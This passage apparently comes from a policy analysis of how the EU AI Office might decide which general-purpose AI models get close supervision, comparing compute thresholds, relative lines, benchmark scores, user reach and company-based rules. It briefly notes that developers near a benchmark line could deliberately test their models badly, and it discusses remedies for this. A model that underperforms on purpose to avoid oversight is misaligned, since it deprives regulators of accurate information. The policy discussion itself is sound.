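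The ECB can also take over supervision of a smaller bank when it sees a need. It did so with PNB Banka in March 2019, at the request of the Latvian authority, and in August it declared the bank failing or likely to fail. A system that sorts institutions by size needs a power like this, because small ones can get into serious trouble too. Germany's Greensill Bank, which the ECB didn't supervise directly, collapsed in 2021 and cost deposit insurers billions of euros.

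The ECB directly supervises about 5% of banks. The same share of 165 models would be eight or nine, close to the number the Office could fully test in a year. The Office could publish criteria for a top group of models, review the list every few months, and add any model after a serious incident or a large jump in capability. Models outside the group would get a short yearly check and a small chance of a spot check, so no provider could be sure of avoiding one. The Office could do this through internal policy, without changing who the law covers.

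The comparison fails because national supervisors oversee the small banks that the ECB leaves alone, while nobody else has the authority to step in if the AI Office leaves a model alone. The ECB also has well over a thousand people working on banking supervision and charges the banks for it.

Banks are also much easier to sort than models. Accountants check a bank's assets, and the total rarely changes much within a year. A model's relative capability can change within weeks, so a three-year wait before leaving the top group would be far too long. Size is also a better guide to damage in banking, because a small bank can usually lose only what its customers and creditors have put into it, while a small developer can publish a model that people misuse worldwide.

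Banks can't open without a licence, which the ECB can withdraw, but AI developers don't need one, and the Office can't shut down a model whose weights are public. The Office would therefore have to decide before release whether an open-weight model belongs in the top group, based on the compute reported in the notification and the provider's own forecasts of the model's capabilities.

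## What moving or replacing the line would change

The AI Office can choose which models to examine closely without a change in the law. The European Commission could also reduce the number of models the Office has to choose from, by raising the compute threshold or sorting models in some other way.

### The power to amend the threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold as technology develops. A delegated act lets the Commission change specified details of a law without a new law. The Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. Its duty to amend the threshold applies only when a change is needed to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission decides when that is.

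Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act, and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council. They have three months to object, and either can extend the deadline by another three. They can block the act but can't rewrite it. An act adopted in January 2027 could therefore take effect in April at the earliest, or in July after an extension, just before the transition period for older models ends.

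*Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, which explains the reasoning behind the threshold, describes it as an initial figure that should change as algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the line, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because cheaper computing lets more developers cross it.

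### No change so far

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the Code of Practice, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025, but preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

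When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, the industry group CCIA complained that the proposal missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). The Omnibus became law in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), and the Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act from that month still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to work on other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a draft update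 since.

### The case for a low, fixed line

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a measure mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. Capability tests and risk estimates are better guides to danger, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and a company doesn't know how many users a model will have until after release. A company can estimate compute before training starts, at almost no cost. It can't easily stay under the line by using less compute, because that normally makes the model worse. Cloud companies could help check the figure without seeing how the model works. And since large training runs are expensive, the threshold spares most small developers.

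Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely. The results of that examination should determine which safeguards the provider needs. They accept some precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as the provider can drop them if they prove unnecessary. If crossing the line only meant sending in a form, a low threshold would do little harm. It would waste a few hours on each harmless model it included, but it would make regulators less likely to miss a dangerous one, which could be a disaster.

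This argument is weaker for the AI Act than for a rule that only required notification, because a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on all the Article 55 duties at once. In the earlier workload example, each additional model also adds 150 hours a year to the Office's work.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommends raising the line to 10^26 FLOP. This is consistent with Heim and Koessler's earlier view that regulators should raise a threshold if it catches models that pose little risk. The study is one of six by outside experts. The JRC (2025) expects them to inform policy, but they don't represent the Commission's position.

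### Where compute misleads

Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year, which compounds to a factor of 6 to 150 over three years. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 could therefore take between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026. To keep covering every model with that capability, the Commission would have to lower the line far enough to include hundreds of models.

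The existing threshold has already missed an important model, and a higher one would miss more. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the standard formula is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Yet V3 became the basis for R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1.

Erben and colleagues think regulators have to decide what the line is for. A regulator that wants to see the most advanced models first has to keep raising it, while one that wants every model with a certain ability has to keep lowering it. They favour using the line to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the best ones available.

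The threshold also leaves out the compute that reasoning models use while they answer, so two models with the same training total can differ a lot in what they can do. Post-training also takes a larger share of training compute than it did. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Erben and colleagues report that roughly 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 went to post-training. A compute threshold would no longer work if developers got most of their gains by using little compute to improve old base models, but Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025.

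The AI Act started out regulating products by their use, whatever the technology. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, makes the more general objection that thresholds based on a single number depart significantly from that principle.

A provider could also fail to declare a training run or understate its size. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring two separate estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's design, which normally agree within a factor of two. The Office could then investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Undeclared runs are harder to find. Cloud companies have useful records, but it is unclear whether the Act gives the Commission access to them.

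A higher line would make hidden training runs easier to find, because far fewer sites have enough chips to reach it. At the speed assumed in the Commission's guidelines, a 100-day run needs about 2,300 Nvidia H100 chips to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 23,000 to reach 10^26.

### Raising the line to 10^26 FLOP

California and New York use 10^26 FLOP in their laws on frontier AI, so using the same line in Europe would also simplify compliance for companies that operate in both places. Kumar and Manning estimate that in April 2025 this change would have reduced the number of public models above the line from about 30 to two. But they expect the number above 10^26 to grow quickly. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

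| End of year | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Models above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | 10 (1 to 20) |
| 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |

The median of 81 for the end of 2028 is close to their median of 77 for the existing line at the end of 2026. Raising the line tenfold therefore buys about two years. A simple formula gives a similar answer:

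t = log 10 / log g

Raising the line from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would give a delay of 1.6 years if training compute grows 4.1 times a year, or 3.3 years if it only doubles each year. The largest known training run has barely grown since early 2025, so the delay could be longer than two years, unless many more companies reach 10^26 in the meantime.

Epoch AI is less optimistic, forecasting about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028 and 235 by 2030 (with a range of 61 to 528). If that forecast is right, the Commission would soon have to raise the line again. Erben and colleagues want a review twice a year, but Parliament and the Council can take six months just to examine a delegated act, so one change could still be waiting for approval when the next review began.

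In the workload example, cutting the number of models from 165 to 81 saves 12,600 hours a year, which is 19% of the total and the work of about eight people. The work on new frontier releases stays the same, because almost all of those models would be above either line. If 15 providers also left the scheme altogether, the Office would save another 9,000 hours.

If the line rose to 10^26 FLOP, the Office would mainly lose early warning, because it would no longer hear about models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP before their developers trained them. This matters most for open-weight models, which developers can't recall once released. The Commission could still designate a dangerous model below the new line, as Erben and colleagues point out, but it would have to find the model and make the case itself. Under the current presumption, the provider has to come forward and argue that its model is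 safe enough to exempt.

One compromise would be to keep notification at 10^25 FLOP and start the heavier Article 55 duties at 10^26. This would be closer to the first filter that Heim and Koessler describe. It would probably need new legislation, because the Act ties both to the same classification.

### A line that follows the largest training run

The Commission could instead set the line at a fraction of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast how many new models a year would be within a factor of ten of that run. Their medians for 2025 to 2028 are 14, 15, 16 and 15, with intervals ranging from 6 to 35. With the line at about a third of the largest run, 6 to 8 new models a year would be above it, and at about a thirtieth, 20 to 24 would be.

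The number stays nearly level because growth in total compute cancels out. Suppose developers use T FLOP in a year to train the models they release, and the largest model takes a share s of it, or sT. If the historical pattern holds, models within a factor of ten of the largest use about 90% of T, and their average size is about 39% of the largest. The number of models, N, is then:

N ≈ 0.9T / (0.39 × sT) ≈ 2.3 / s

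Total compute, T, drops out of the calculation, so it can quadruple every year without changing N, the number of models in the band. N changes only if the industry becomes more or less concentrated. Kumar and Manning's assumptions for s, the largest model's share of the compute, centre on about 16%, which gives 14 or 15 models. A share of 5% would give about 46 models, and a share of 50% about five.

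These figures count only new models each year, but the Office also supervises older ones. If every model stays in the class permanently, the medians for 2025 to 2028 add up to 60. A moving line saves much more work if models leave the class once the frontier has moved far enough ahead. The table applies this to the workload example, with 40 providers and 12 new frontier releases a year in every row. The rows for the relative line count only models released from 2025 onwards.

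| Line | Models at the end of 2028 | Hours of work a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 66,750 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 54,150 |
| A tenth of the largest run, no model leaves | 60 | 51,000 |
| A tenth of the largest run, models leave after two years | 31 | 46,650 |

A relative line set at a tenth of the largest known training run would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, since that run used about 5 × 10^26. This is lower than California's line but just high enough to exclude Llama 3.1 405B. If one company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the line would jump to 5 × 10^26 and most other frontier models would fall below it, although they had not become safer. Basing the line on the general trend among frontier models, as Erben and colleagues suggest, would avoid such jumps.

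Publishing a line set at exactly a tenth of the largest training run would also make the size of that run public. The Commission knows this figure from notifications, at least among models bound for Europe, but it is secret. Erben and colleagues worry that leading companies would choose what to disclose in order to move the line. Smaller developers would find it harder to plan, because training takes two to six months and the line could move during that time. Kumar and Manning describe a version that fixes the line for three months at a time, and Erben and colleagues want regulators to publish the range they expect for future thresholds.

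The Commission would also need to write the formula into a single delegated act, since it couldn't pass a new act every few months. Article 51(3) lets it amend the threshold, but it is uncertain whether that includes replacing a number with a formula.

### Testing what a model can do

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, propose measuring capability directly, in another of the JRC studies. They argue that benchmark results reflect things that compute leaves out, such as the quality of the training data. Models that do well on one general benchmark also tend to do well on others, so a weighted average of a few tests can stand in for general capability. Their example gives each of four tests its own weight:

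| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Hard mathematics problems | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

To score a model, the regulator multiplies each result (as a fraction of 1) by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. The weights come from a statistical analysis of more than 30 models. The regulator picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as well has high-impact capabilities. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold is 0.99.

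A model that gets 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 85% on HumanEval has a combined score of 0.87, which leaves it outside the class. Five more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would raise the score to 1.04 and bring the model into the class. A developer near the line therefore has a reason to test its model badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose specifying exactly how to run each test, banning training on the questions, and letting the regulator's own result override a lower one from the provider. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would notice.

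To save money, they would test in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro could stop there, and only models that passed the early tests would go on to more expensive ones, including programming tasks for agents. As a rough guide, no benchmark should cost more than $1,000 or take a skilled person more than three days, so a set of six would take at most 18 working days per model. Repeating all six for 20 models at that pace would take Office staff about 2,900 hours, roughly as long as one full safety evaluation in the earlier estimate.

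The number of models this leaves depends almost entirely on the reference model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and many much smaller models have since caught up with it, so using it as the reference now could cover more models than the compute threshold does. Using a current frontier model might leave only a handful. Hobbhahn and colleagues want to update the tests and the threshold every six months, so that older models can drop out as the best ones improve. In 2025, they already thought the best models might have reached the ceiling on HumanEval.

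Because the score is an average, it can miss a model that is dangerous in only one field, such as biology. The tests also require a finished model, so they can't replace the notice the Office gets before training. They would work better as a second step after the compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler would use them.

### Counting users

A test based on reach would cover widely used models whether or not they are near the frontier. Röttger and colleagues propose monthly reporting, which would probably apply to a company once it had some thousands of users. They expect this to cover hundreds of companies. The Office would add up the reported figures for each model, and reach would start to count towards systemic risk at perhaps several million users.

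Companies that host models would submit the reports along with those that develop them, because a host such as Amazon may serve many users of another company's model. Röttger and colleagues considered public signs of popularity, such as downloads and search traffic, but found them too loosely connected to actual use. They also rejected surveys, since most people don't know which version of a model they are using. Nobody knows yet how users are spread across models, so they suggest collecting reports for several months before choosing the threshold.

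Reach has one advantage over compute for classifying older models. A model's training compute never falls, but its user numbers fall when people move to something newer, so a model classified by reach can leave the class without anyone having to argue that it is harmless.

If the Commission added reach, measured by number of users, to the current rules, the Office would have more models to supervise. Röttger and colleagues warn that this could distract from frontier risks and strain the regulator, which would need experts on bias and public opinion as well as on security. Using reach instead of compute would be worse, because a test based on millions of users would have missed Mythos 5, one of the most dangerous models of 2026, which Anthropic first released only to selected partners.

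### Regulating the company

The Commission could also decide which companies need supervision, rather than which models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) mentions governance focused on developers as one possible response to the weaknesses of compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) makes a fuller case for it and suggests a company's spending on AI research as a possible trigger for supervision.

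California's 2025 law on frontier AI already combines the two approaches. It applies to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, but places its heaviest duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a company-wide safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

Such rules could save the AI Office a lot of work. Suppose it supervised 15 companies and spent 1,000 hours a year on each, instead of 600, to cover all of that company's existing models. Adding 12 new frontier releases at 1,500 hours each would bring the total to 33,000 hours, about half the 66,750 in the example with 165 models. The Office would also not need to decide whether GPT-5.5 is a new model or a version of GPT-5.

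Rules that apply to companies would handle several problems better than a compute line does. More efficient training wouldn't free a large developer from supervision, and neither would improving an old base model. The rules could also clearly cover models that a company uses only internally, where the AI Act's reach is in dispute.

A threshold based on company revenue would be worst at catching newcomers. It would probably have missed DeepSeek, which was a small company with little revenue when it released R1. It would also miss a small group that publishes a powerful open-weight model, unless the law kept a compute or capability test for companies below the threshold. Switching to a revenue threshold would also need new legislation, because the AI Act's duties apply to providers of particular models and a delegated act can't change that.

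### Letting models out one at a time

The existing law already gives providers two ways to contest a model's classification. A provider can rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months.

Both take staff time, because someone has to check the evidence and write a decision that would stand up in court. An early rebuttal is particularly difficult because, as Erben and colleagues note, a provider has no finished model to test before training and must rely largely on comparisons with existing ones.

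Kumar and Manning's medians put 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028. If each case took an illustrative 80 hours, reviewing them all would take 6,720 hours, or more than four people's work for a year. Each successful case would then save the Office 150 hours a year, so the savings would equal the time spent reviewing it in a little over six months. A refusal would save no time, and some providers could apply again.

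The Commission could make these cases much quicker by publishing a standard set of benchmarks and the scores below which it would normally accept a rebuttal. If that cut each review to ten hours, all 84 would take 840 hours. But Article 52 allows a rebuttal only where a model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, and it would be hard to call 84 models exceptions. For a group that large, a delegated act would be legally safer and take the Office less time.
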